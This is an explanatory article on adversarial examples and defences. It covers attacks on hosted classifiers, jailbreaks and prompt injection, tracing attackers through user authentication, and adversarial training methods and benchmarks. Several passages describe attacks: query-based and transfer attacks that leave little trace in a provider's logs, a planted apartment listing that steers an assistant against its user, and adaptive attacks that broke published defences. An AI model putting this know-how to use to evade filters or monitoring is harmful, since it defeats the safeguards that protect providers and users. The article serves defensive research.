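# Training models to resist adversarial examples, and authenticating users so that online attacks can be traced

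## Evasion attacks on a hosted model

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The attacker does not tamper with the model's training or break into the computers that run it. According to the textbook chapter *Security and Privacy*, spammers have used such attacks since the early days of spam filters, misspelling the words that a filter looks for. In 2013, two research groups independently found how to compute alterations that make a neural network give wrong answers. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, one of the groups also gave the altered inputs their usual name, adversarial examples.

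Many models are now hosted, which means that a company, called the provider, keeps the model on its own servers while outsiders send inputs and get outputs back. The provider can train the model to resist altered inputs. It can also require users to identify themselves, so that it can notice, trace and sanction anyone who searches for such inputs. Identification only helps if the attacker uses the provider's service while searching, and some attackers do all their searching elsewhere.

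### What counts as an adversarial example

Take a classifier $f$, a function that gives each input $x$ a label. If $x$ is an image, it is a long list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel. Suppose the right label is $y$ and the model gets it right. An adversarial example is an altered input $x+\delta$ for which

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

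Here $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) uses nearly this definition and adds a condition it needs, that $\varepsilon$ is small enough to leave the true answer unchanged. For example, a picture of a dog with a little noise added still shows a dog.

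Researchers mostly use two measures of distance. The $\ell_2$ distance is straight-line distance, which combines the changes over the whole image. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255. Changes this small can still harm the model because the attacker can change every value at once, in whichever directions hurt the model most. Even the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 60,000 images in ten classes, each contain 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels, three colours).

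Such inputs exist because a model learns only an approximation of the boundary between, for example, violent and harmless pictures. Where the learned boundary differs from the real one, an input can cross one without crossing the other.

*Security and Privacy* gives the example of a photo-sharing site whose model screens uploads for depictions of violence. Users can't access the model directly, but anyone can upload a picture and see whether the site flags it. An adversarial example for this site is a picture that any person would call violent but the model doesn't flag.

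The site's attackers have no reason to stay within $\varepsilon$, which is a convention for measurement. They only need viewers to still see the violence. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, such as fake login pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. A model could resist every change within 8/255 and still misclassify a cropped image.

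### What the attacker has, and what the provider sees

The best-equipped attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. This is the white-box case. With the weights one can compute a gradient, which tells the attacker, for every value in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would make the model's answer worse. The standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats one step:

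$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right).$$

$L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping brings the picture back within the budget if a step takes it outside. The attacker runs all of this on their own machine, so the provider sees nothing until the finished picture arrives. Outsiders can get the weights if the provider publishes them or is careless with them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how a badly configured server at the face-recognition company Clearview AI exposed source code and credentials, which were enough for a thief to download information about its models.

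An attacker without the model's weights (the black-box case) has to learn from its outputs. Suppose the photo site returned a confidence score with each decision, such as "violent, 0.83". The attacker could alter the picture slightly, upload it, keep the change if the score fell, and repeat. Enough trials give an estimate of the gradient. The provider receives every step of this search as a series of nearly identical pictures.

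A site can reveal less by returning only the label, flagged or not flagged. The attacker then has to search along the model's decision boundary, which takes more uploads. The first label-only attack needed over 100,000 queries, and later ones cut that by a factor of ten to a thousand, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. They ran several such attacks on a classifier of ordinary photographs and found median totals between 328 and 9,731 queries. In every case, at least half of the queries returned the label the attacker wanted to avoid.

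On the photo site each of those is a violent picture that the filter catches. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

$$Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$, the cost of any upload, is close to nothing (Facebook users could put 1,000 images into an album at once), while $c_{\text{flagged}}$ may be the loss of an account. The thriftiest attack they measured, with its 328 queries, had 244 flagged. Their own redesign of it makes a bit less than half as many flagged queries, which would still leave roughly a hundred. It is hard to imagine a site that lets one account post a hundred violent pictures before it acts.

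The last sort of attacker trains a similar model as a substitute, runs a white-box attack on it, and uploads the result to the real site. This can work because an adversarial example that fools one model will often fool another that does the same task, even if the two learned from different data. This transfer attack sometimes fails, though Chen and colleagues call it surprisingly effective. The provider again sees only the final upload. Chen and colleagues propose to catch attackers by comparing each query with earlier ones, but they acknowledge that their method cannot detect an attack that makes no queries.

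In intermediate cases, the provider receives traffic from the attacker, but it need not contain the near-duplicate queries that reveal an attack. For example, security researchers noticed that the email firm Proofpoint included its model's outputs in the headers of messages it scanned. They sent it many emails, collected the outputs, trained a substitute model on them and attacked the substitute. Eykholt and colleagues, who are otherwise very confident in monitoring, concede that an attacker could train a substitute on benign queries, and they leave that problem open.

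*SoK* (Suya and Hong, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorts attackers by how detailed the feedback is, whether they can query interactively, and how much useful data they already hold. An attacker can have several of these advantages at once. Suya and Hong gave substitute models to a weak query-based attack, and the result overturned a published claim that a newer attack was better. The query counts above are for attackers who start with only the picture. An attacker who does most of the work offline and uses the site only for final adjustments would presumably appear much less in its logs.

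### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The definition has to be looser for language models. Text has no pixels to adjust slightly, and changing even one word is visible, so there is no agreed $\varepsilon$. A successful attack produces an unwanted response or action instead of a wrong label. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless treats attacks on language models as part of the same problem that researchers had studied in images for a decade, and divides them by who is attacking whom.

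In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce output that the provider has trained it to refuse. *Security and Privacy* gives a mild example in which the user asks the model to pretend to be an evil character in a play. The user hopes that the model will write dialogue containing what it would refuse to give as advice.

In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an AI assistant to look for an apartment. A landlord has planted text in a listing to make the assistant pick that apartment regardless of what the user wants. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads in one stream, and nothing reliably distinguishes them. NIST compares it to a decades-old database flaw in which text typed into a form runs as a command.

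Authenticating users is a poor way to trace this attack. The request comes from the account of the person looking for an apartment, who has done nothing wrong. NIST notes that in such attacks the user is often the one harmed. The landlord may have no account with the provider at all. A landlord who tests wordings on the same assistant beforehand does need an account, and OpenAI hopes that its monitors will catch people developing injections on its platform. But testing on a model with public weights leaves no such record, and NIST notes that attack strings found on open models can transfer to closed ones.

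In November 2025, OpenAI had not seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale. By August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for it. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, March 2026) adds that the most effective real cases increasingly resemble social engineering, in which attackers deceive people into doing what they want. These attacks are harder to filter because a plausible request contains no unusual string to detect.

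### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly when an attacker alters each input within the budget. Eykholt and colleagues report both for a mid-sized image classifier on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They trained it once in the standard way and once with adversarial training, which generates attacks against the model during training and teaches it to label them correctly.

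| Training | No attack | PGD (has the weights) | Square Attack (has confidence scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.07% | 2.25% | 42.67% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 51.59% | 81.32% |

The standard model is very accurate on clean inputs but nearly useless under PGD attack. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by ten points and raises accuracy against PGD by 49 points.

The last column deserves some suspicion. Anyone who had tested the adversarially trained model with Square Attack alone would have concluded that attacks barely touch it, at 81% against 83%. PGD takes the same model down to 52%. A measured robust accuracy is only ever an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it and no attack can raise it. (For language models researchers usually report the attack success rate, where low is good, and a weak attack flatters the defence in the same way.)

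Defences therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Some early defences for image classifiers unintentionally worked by making the gradient useless, so PGD failed and the measured robust accuracy was high. An attacker who knew this could compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of the part that obstructed it, and so defeat the defence. NIST lists other defences that failed against adaptive attacks. One team got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another broke 13 defences with attacks tailored to each. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere bypassed 12 published defences that protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates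 near zero. Many such papers had tested against fixed lists of old attacks.

Eykholt and colleagues think that this standard has become unfair. Researchers grant the attacker knowledge of the defence and unlimited queries, but don't let the defender detect those queries. Nobody judges a login page by assuming that an attacker can guess passwords forever. At two large security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences, and they blame the imbalance partly on reviewers who reject any defence that might conceivably fail. They have a point about unlimited queries, because a provider that monitors its users can make it harder to search for adversarial examples. But that doesn't justify testing a defence only against old attacks, and monitoring can't stop a search by an attacker who has the weights or a good substitute model, since that attacker doesn't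 need to query the provider to search.

### From a request to a sanction

To monitor users, a provider must be able to tell them apart. When someone uploads a violent picture to the photo site, the login links the request to an account, and checking that link is called authentication. Identity verification links the account to a real person or organisation, for example through a phone number or passport scan. If the site finds that the picture was deliberately made to evade its filter, it can trace the picture to the account and then to the person, which is called attribution. It can then impose a sanction, such as a ban. Deterrence occurs when the prospect of a sanction discourages people who have not yet attacked, and it depends on their expecting every link to hold.

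NIST says only that vetting users and restricting access after violations "may enhance" the monitoring of a language model. The caution is fair, because even a good log shows only which account made an upload, and the owner of a blocked account can claim that someone else was using it. Identity checks may also rely on a model that people try to evade. In the second half of 2020, the verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

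A banned attacker can come back under a new account, and Chen and colleagues build this into their measure of success. They assume that every account costs something to open, such as a working phone number or a valid credit card, and that the provider cancels the account as soon as it detects an attack in progress. The cost of an attack is then the number of times the provider detects it, multiplied by the price of an account.

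## How adversarial training works in image classifiers

Adversarial training works the same way regardless of who sends an image, so it needs no accounts or logs. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an early form in 2014, but attackers who altered an image in several small steps instead of one large one could still fool the resulting models. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained models against this stronger attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and most later versions build on their method.

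### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights, written $\theta$, that make the average loss $L$ small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each picture first, and look for weights that keep the loss small anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker, who takes the weights as fixed and, for each picture $x$ with correct label $y$, looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that makes the loss largest. The minimum outside represents the trainer, who chooses the weights that make this largest loss as small as possible on average over all pictures ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average).

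If the trainer got the worst-case loss for a picture close to zero, no allowed change could make the model mislabel it, including changes nobody has tried yet. Defending against a list of known attacks doesn't provide that guarantee. However, nobody can compute the worst change exactly for a large neural network, so trainers use an approximate attack. If that attack misses the worst change, the loss they measure is too low.

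### A linear model by hand

For a linear model the worst change is easy to find. Take a model that multiplies three input values by the weights (2, −1, 0.5), adds up the results, and gives the label "positive" if the score is above zero. The input (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) scores

$$2(0.3) - 1(0.2) + 0.5(0.4) = 0.6.$$

An attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ wants to push the score below zero. The first and third weights are positive, so the attacker lowers those values. The second weight is negative, so the attacker raises that one. Using the whole budget each time gives $\delta = (-\varepsilon, +\varepsilon, -\varepsilon)$ and a new score of

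$$0.6 - 2\varepsilon - \varepsilon - 0.5\varepsilon = 0.6 - 3.5\varepsilon.$$

The label flips once $\varepsilon$ passes 0.6/3.5, or about 0.171. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacked input is (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and still scores 0.25. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it is (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) and scores −0.1.

The number 3.5 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the sum has 3,072 terms. Even if the absolute values averaged only 0.01, a budget of 8/255 could change the score by almost 1 without changing any pixel value by more than about 3% of its range.

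We now train this model for one step with a budget of 0.1, the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, and a step size of 1. Training on the attacked input changes the weights to about (2.09, −0.87, 0.63), and the label then stays the same under any change up to 0.197. The same step on the unaltered input gives (2.11, −0.93, 0.64) and a limit of 0.191. Both steps help, but the attacked input helps more because its larger second value shrinks the negative weight faster. Over many steps, this favours weights that reach a high score without being large in total.

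### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network the gradient does the job that the weights did above. The difference is that a network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so one big step in the initial direction can land somewhere harmless. That is why PGD takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The full training loop is:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and add random noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every value.
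2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each picture, and keep only its signs.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
4. Where the total change to a value now exceeds $\varepsilon$, cut it back to $\varepsilon$. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked pictures and their original labels, and update the weights.
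7. Discard the attacked pictures and take the next batch.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an attack with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the colour scale of 0 to 255. The steps can therefore move a value by up to 14 in total, nearly the full distance from −8 to +8 around its original value. The team saw no need to restart the attack several times on one batch, because each picture gets a new random start the next time it is used.

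Adversarial training with PGD might have failed, because the loss inside the budget has many separate peaks and PGD could have stopped at a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The peaks it found were far apart but almost equal in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they said an isolated, much higher peak could still exist. Results from later attacks mostly support the conjecture. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD in the original tests, and their method is listed at 44.04% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published models with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks.

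The weight update in step 6 also needs a justification, because it treats the worst change as fixed even though that change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst point still gives a direction that lowers the worst loss. Neural networks aren't quite smooth, and PGD finds only approximate peaks, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In the experiments, though, the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily.

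The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn the ordinary task well assigned every picture to the same class when trained with PGD. Keeping a whole box of altered pictures on the right side of a boundary requires a more complicated boundary than separating only the original pictures.

### TRADES

The min-max objective has no direct setting for how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) added one in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They express the robust error as the sum of the ordinary error, from pictures the model got wrong before the attack, and a boundary error, from pictures it got right but that lay within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary.

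An artificial example shows that ordinary accuracy and robustness can conflict. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the right label switches every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows every switch makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can flip every one of its answers. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked, so its robust error is much lower. The example proves that a conflict can exist, but real images of dogs and cats don't alternate like this, so it doesn't show how severe the conflict is in photographs.

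Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left\{ L(f(X),Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(X), f(X')\big)\right\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture $X$ with label $Y$. For the second term, the attack looks for the altered picture $X'$ on which the model's output differs most from its output on $X$. This term doesn't use $Y$. At $X$ itself the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero, so TRADES changes step 1 of the loop slightly, starting the attack from $X$ plus a tiny amount of random noise.

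The weight $1/\lambda$ (many later papers call it $\beta$) controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at a weight of 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at 5. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 improved robust accuracy much less than raising it from 0.1 to 1, and reduced clean accuracy slightly more.

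TRADES scales less well to tasks with many classes, according to *THAT* (2021). The usual measure of disagreement between the model's outputs on the original and adversarial images adds up a contribution from every class, and with hundreds of classes the unlikely ones dominate the sum. Training then mainly reduces small differences in the probabilities of unlikely classes, such as "teapot" for a picture of a dog.

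### Free and fast training

Each PGD step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so seven-step training takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. Two variants reduce the computation by changing how the training loop generates adversarial images.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows that the backward pass that calculates the gradient for the weights can also calculate the gradient for the picture, with almost no extra computation. The method updates the weights and moves the picture one step, repeating this $m$ times on the same batch. It also makes $m$ times fewer passes through the data, so the total work stays about the same as in ordinary training. With $m=8$, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, against 5,418 for seven-step PGD, and the model did about as well under attack. If $m$ is too large, accuracy on unaltered pictures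 falls because the model trains on the same few pictures for too long at a stretch. Researchers still use the method, including for the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

Free training has an odd feature. When a new batch begins, the attack starts from the change it computed for the previous batch, which contained different pictures. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, saw little reason why that should be a good place to start, and guessed that any start other than zero would do. They went back to the single-step attack of 2014, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, and added a random start. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they measured:

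| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The random start turns a useless defence into a decent one. Fast training is as effective as PGD training, as Wong and colleagues claim, if one compares it with the PGD results published in 2017. But in their own table, PGD is still more than four points ahead when both methods use the same modern shortcuts.

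### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.00% show what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to classify the exact pictures that a single step produces, but other pictures within the budget still fool it. The loss around each training picture has become so curved that a step along the gradient from the starting point no longer produces a picture that fools the model, which makes the training loss misleadingly low.

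In a failed run, accuracy against PGD rises normally at first, then suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. Clean accuracy does not reveal this collapse, and the two failed runs have some of the highest clean accuracies in the table. The remedy is to run PGD periodically on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy collapses. This preserved part of the failed runs' robustness, with accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38% against PGD, but clean accuracy fell to about 71% because training ended so early.

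Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by adding variety. Without it, each value in an attacked picture changes by exactly $\varepsilon$ or not at all, so the model never trains on changes in between. A step of 16/255 from a random start has the same problem, since it pushes every value to the edge of the allowed range.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different explanation. A random start followed by a step makes the total change shorter on average, because part of the step often undoes the noise. The straight-line approximation behind the single step is more accurate over a shorter distance. The failure at 16/255 also fits this explanation, since the changes there are at full length again. To test the idea about variety, the paper also reports a modified ten-step PGD scheme, which did as well as the ordinary one (50.64% against 50.48%).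 This result counts against variety as the main cause. The paper also reports that a random start no longer prevents the collapse when the budget is larger.

Even at the usual budget, the random start seems mainly to delay the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports an experiment that used no random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began. The model lost and regained its robustness several times and ended up robust, so the collapse is reversible if someone notices it quickly.

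There are now many remedies for this collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists methods that learn better starting points, one that uses stronger noise and drops the projection, and one (GradAlign) that penalises the model when its gradients at the unaltered and attacked pictures point in different directions. It also argues that none of them adequately explains why the collapse happens. The problem was still a standard test for new methods in 2026. *SORA* (2026), for example, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging how well competing methods avoid the collapse.

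### Robust overfitting and weight perturbation

Multi-step training fails more gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with PGD and lowered the learning rate, the size of each weight update, after 100 passes through the data. Just after that, the model mislabelled 43.2% of attacked test pictures, its best result. Further training raised this to 51.4% by the end.

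Robust overfitting doesn't show in the training curve, because accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports a similar run in which, after 200 passes, the model was right on 84% of attacked training pictures but only 43% of attacked test pictures. In ordinary training the corresponding gap is below ten points. Checking PGD accuracy on training data is enough to catch catastrophic overfitting, but not robust overfitting. For that, trainers have to set some pictures aside, attack those too, and keep the weights that did best on them.

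Stopping training at the right time can make a model much more robust. Zhang and colleagues had reported a large advantage for TRADES over the model of Mądry and colleagues, but Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training matched TRADES when stopped early (43.2% robust error against 43.4%). Much of the reported advantage may therefore have come from when training was stopped rather than from the TRADES loss function.

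But stopping early also wastes half of the training run. Adversarial weight perturbation tries to make the later passes useful. The idea comes from looking at how the loss changes when one nudges the weights. While test robustness is still improving, small nudges barely matter, and the loss surface around the current weights is flat. Once robust overfitting sets in, the surface becomes steep, and the same nudges raise the loss a lot. Weight perturbation therefore adds a second attack, on the weights:

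$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\rho(\theta+v), \qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\| \text{ for each layer } l,$$

where $\rho$ is the average worst-case loss from the min-max objective and $\gamma$ is small, for example 0.005. In the loop, this comes between steps 5 and 6. After PGD has altered the pictures, the trainer moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch, computes the usual update from there, applies it, and then takes the nudge away again. Training takes about 8% longer.

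On CIFAR-10 this raised the best robust accuracy during training from 52.8% to 55.4%. It raised robust accuracy at the end of the run even more, from 44.4% to 54.7%, which almost eliminated the late decline. Random nudges were much less effective. They had to be about 200 times larger to flatten the surface as much, and at that size they damaged training. Flatness alone isn't sufficient. The early-stopped model had the flattest surface of those compared but was not the most robust, because it had learned too little. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) observes that most methods against robust overfitting lead to flatter surfaces, including several designed for other reasons.

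### Synthetic images

A model that correctly classifies 84% of attacked training pictures but only 43% of attacked test pictures has mostly learned the particular pictures it was trained on. The obvious fix is to train on more pictures, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training. Since 2021, researchers have generated extra ones with diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from pictures. Such a network can start from pure noise and produce a new picture by removing the noise in many small steps.

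In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained with TRADES and varied the share of each batch drawn from 50 million generated pictures. Robust accuracy against 40-step PGD was 56.9% with real pictures only, 62.6% with 10% generated pictures, 71.3% with half, and 73.8% with 90%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77% to 94%. Training on generated pictures alone gave 73.6% robust accuracy.

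The reason is probably repetition. Over 1,000 passes, training on real pictures alone uses each photograph 1,000 times. At 90% generated pictures, it uses each photograph about 100 times and each generated picture about once, so the model has much less opportunity to memorise them. The comparison somewhat understates how well real pictures alone can work, because Wu and colleagues always tested the final weights instead of stopping early. By then, the model trained only on photographs had presumably been overfitting for hundreds of passes. The advantage over a model stopped at the right time would be smaller, but still large. On RobustBench, the same type of network improved from 57.1% in a 2020 entry without extra data to 70.7% in a 2023 entry with 50 million synthetic pictures.

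Generated pictures help even when the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10 and had no additional photographs to learn from. RobustBench doesn't count synthetic pictures as extra data. They help because the classifier needs a boundary that stays away from the whole region where pictures lie, not just the right answer at 50,000 points, and generated pictures fill in the gaps between the real ones. Unlabelled photographs had already helped in a similar way, and the second term of TRADES can use them directly because it needs no label.

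Poor pictures fill the gaps badly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, made training sets with seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is zero for a perfect match. Their worst set had an FID of 35.5 and their best 1.65. They then trained networks of many sizes and fitted a formula for the loss, which in slightly simplified notation is

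$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{d}.$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. More pictures shrink the middle term. The last term doesn't contain $D$, so generating more pictures doesn't reduce the damage that bad pictures do there. According to the fits, if the available computation grows tenfold, the best number of pictures grows about 2.7-fold with a good generator and only 1.9-fold with the worst one, and the rest of the added computation should go into a larger network.

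Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images to train their best model. Almost everything else in their recipe is described above. They use ten PGD steps of size 2/255 and the TRADES loss with a weight of 5. They also average the model's weights during training and soften the labels a little so the model isn't pushed towards complete certainty.

### Transformers and larger datasets

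For years, nearly all the best robust models on CIFAR-10 were WideResNets, convolutional networks that process an image by combining information from small neighbouring regions. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. This flexibility makes them overfit on small datasets, so early attempts to train them adversarially fell short. Wu and colleagues' experiments with mixed data suggest that the main obstacle was a shortage of images.

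Their largest transformer reached about 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues got from a WideResNet with more and better synthetic images. The title of their paper somewhat overstates this lead. When both models were trained on the same 50 million images for 2,000 passes, a transformer with 85 million weights scored 71.3%, slightly more than the 70.7% scored by a WideResNet with 267 million. The largest transformer's further improvement came from its greater size and five times as many passes. Transformers also needed different training settings. The standard optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, failed badly on them, and the best TRADES weight was 3, whereas earlier work on WideResNets had found 5.

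More real data alone seems unlikely to make adversarial training unnecessary. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3 percentage points, while ten times as many weights lowered it by about 13. By their fitted line, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the success rate only from about 36% to 23%. This probably overstates the effect of data, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. The quality of the data mattered as well. The most robust model, with an attack success rate of 10.3%, was trained on a carefully selected dataset much smaller than the largest ones.

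These results don't carry over directly to PGD, because Zimmerli and colleagues used attacks that ignore the model's gradients and don't limit how much the picture changes. The attacks included laying coloured geometric patterns over the picture, changing its artistic style, and blurring it. A model can do well on these and still fail completely against an attacker who has its weights. However, these attacks are closer to what users of a photo-sharing site might try. Zimmerli and colleagues also tested a form of adversarial training by retraining three networks on pictures covered with the patterns. The networks then did well on patterns of other shapes, but not on patterns in colours left out of the training.

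## What adversarial training costs and where it stops

Researchers used to test the robustness of their own models with PGD, at settings they chose. Croce and Hein (2020) found that the measured robustness was nearly always too high, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD takes steps of a fixed size, which may not suit the model. It also usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which almost vanishes when a model gives its answer a probability near 1. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers but pushes the probability of each one close to 1. PGD then has no usable gradient to follow, and the model looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published model with this problem. When they divided its scores by a constant, PGD began to work.

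Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn and needs no tuning:

- Auto-PGD starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best picture so far.
- A second Auto-PGD follows a different loss, which divides the gap between the right class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant then makes no difference.
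- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack ignores gradients and uses up to 5,000 queries per picture, which helps against models whose gradients mislead.

AutoAttack runs several attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the gap was more than ten points for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since an attack tailored to a specific defence may still do better.

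RobustBench ranks models by this test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that it excludes models that have zero gradients, act randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because such designs often stop standard attacks without making the model much more robust. If someone finds a better attack on a listed model, the table shows the lower figure. These are some rows from the April 2026 copy of RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

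| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Extra photographs, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic pictures, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training clearly works, but progress has slowed. The leading entry was almost two years old when this copy of the table was made. The table doesn't include Wu and colleagues' large transformer, which reached about 75%. An attacker with the weights can still make the leading model mislabel about a fifth of the pictures it labels correctly when they are unaltered.

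Plain adversarial training has held up much better than additions to it, several of which at first appeared to improve on it. A model with a "neural ODE" block scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% against adversarial examples transferred from the model it was built on. An add-on called MeanSparse appeared to raise the leading model's score to 75.28%, but a tailored attack reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the score without the add-on.

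More classes make the task much harder. On CIFAR-100, which has equally small pictures in 100 classes, the top entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

### Training and testing time

Each attack step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so training with $K$ steps should take about $K+1$ times as long as usual, or 11 times with ten steps. Bartoldson and colleagues counted more carefully and got nine times. They measured computation in forward passes. A backward pass takes about one unit if it computes a gradient only for the picture and two if it also computes one for the weights, so an ordinary update, including its forward pass, takes three. Their update takes 27: 20 for the ten attack steps, one for the output on the unaltered picture, and six for the TRADES loss, which processes both versions of each picture.

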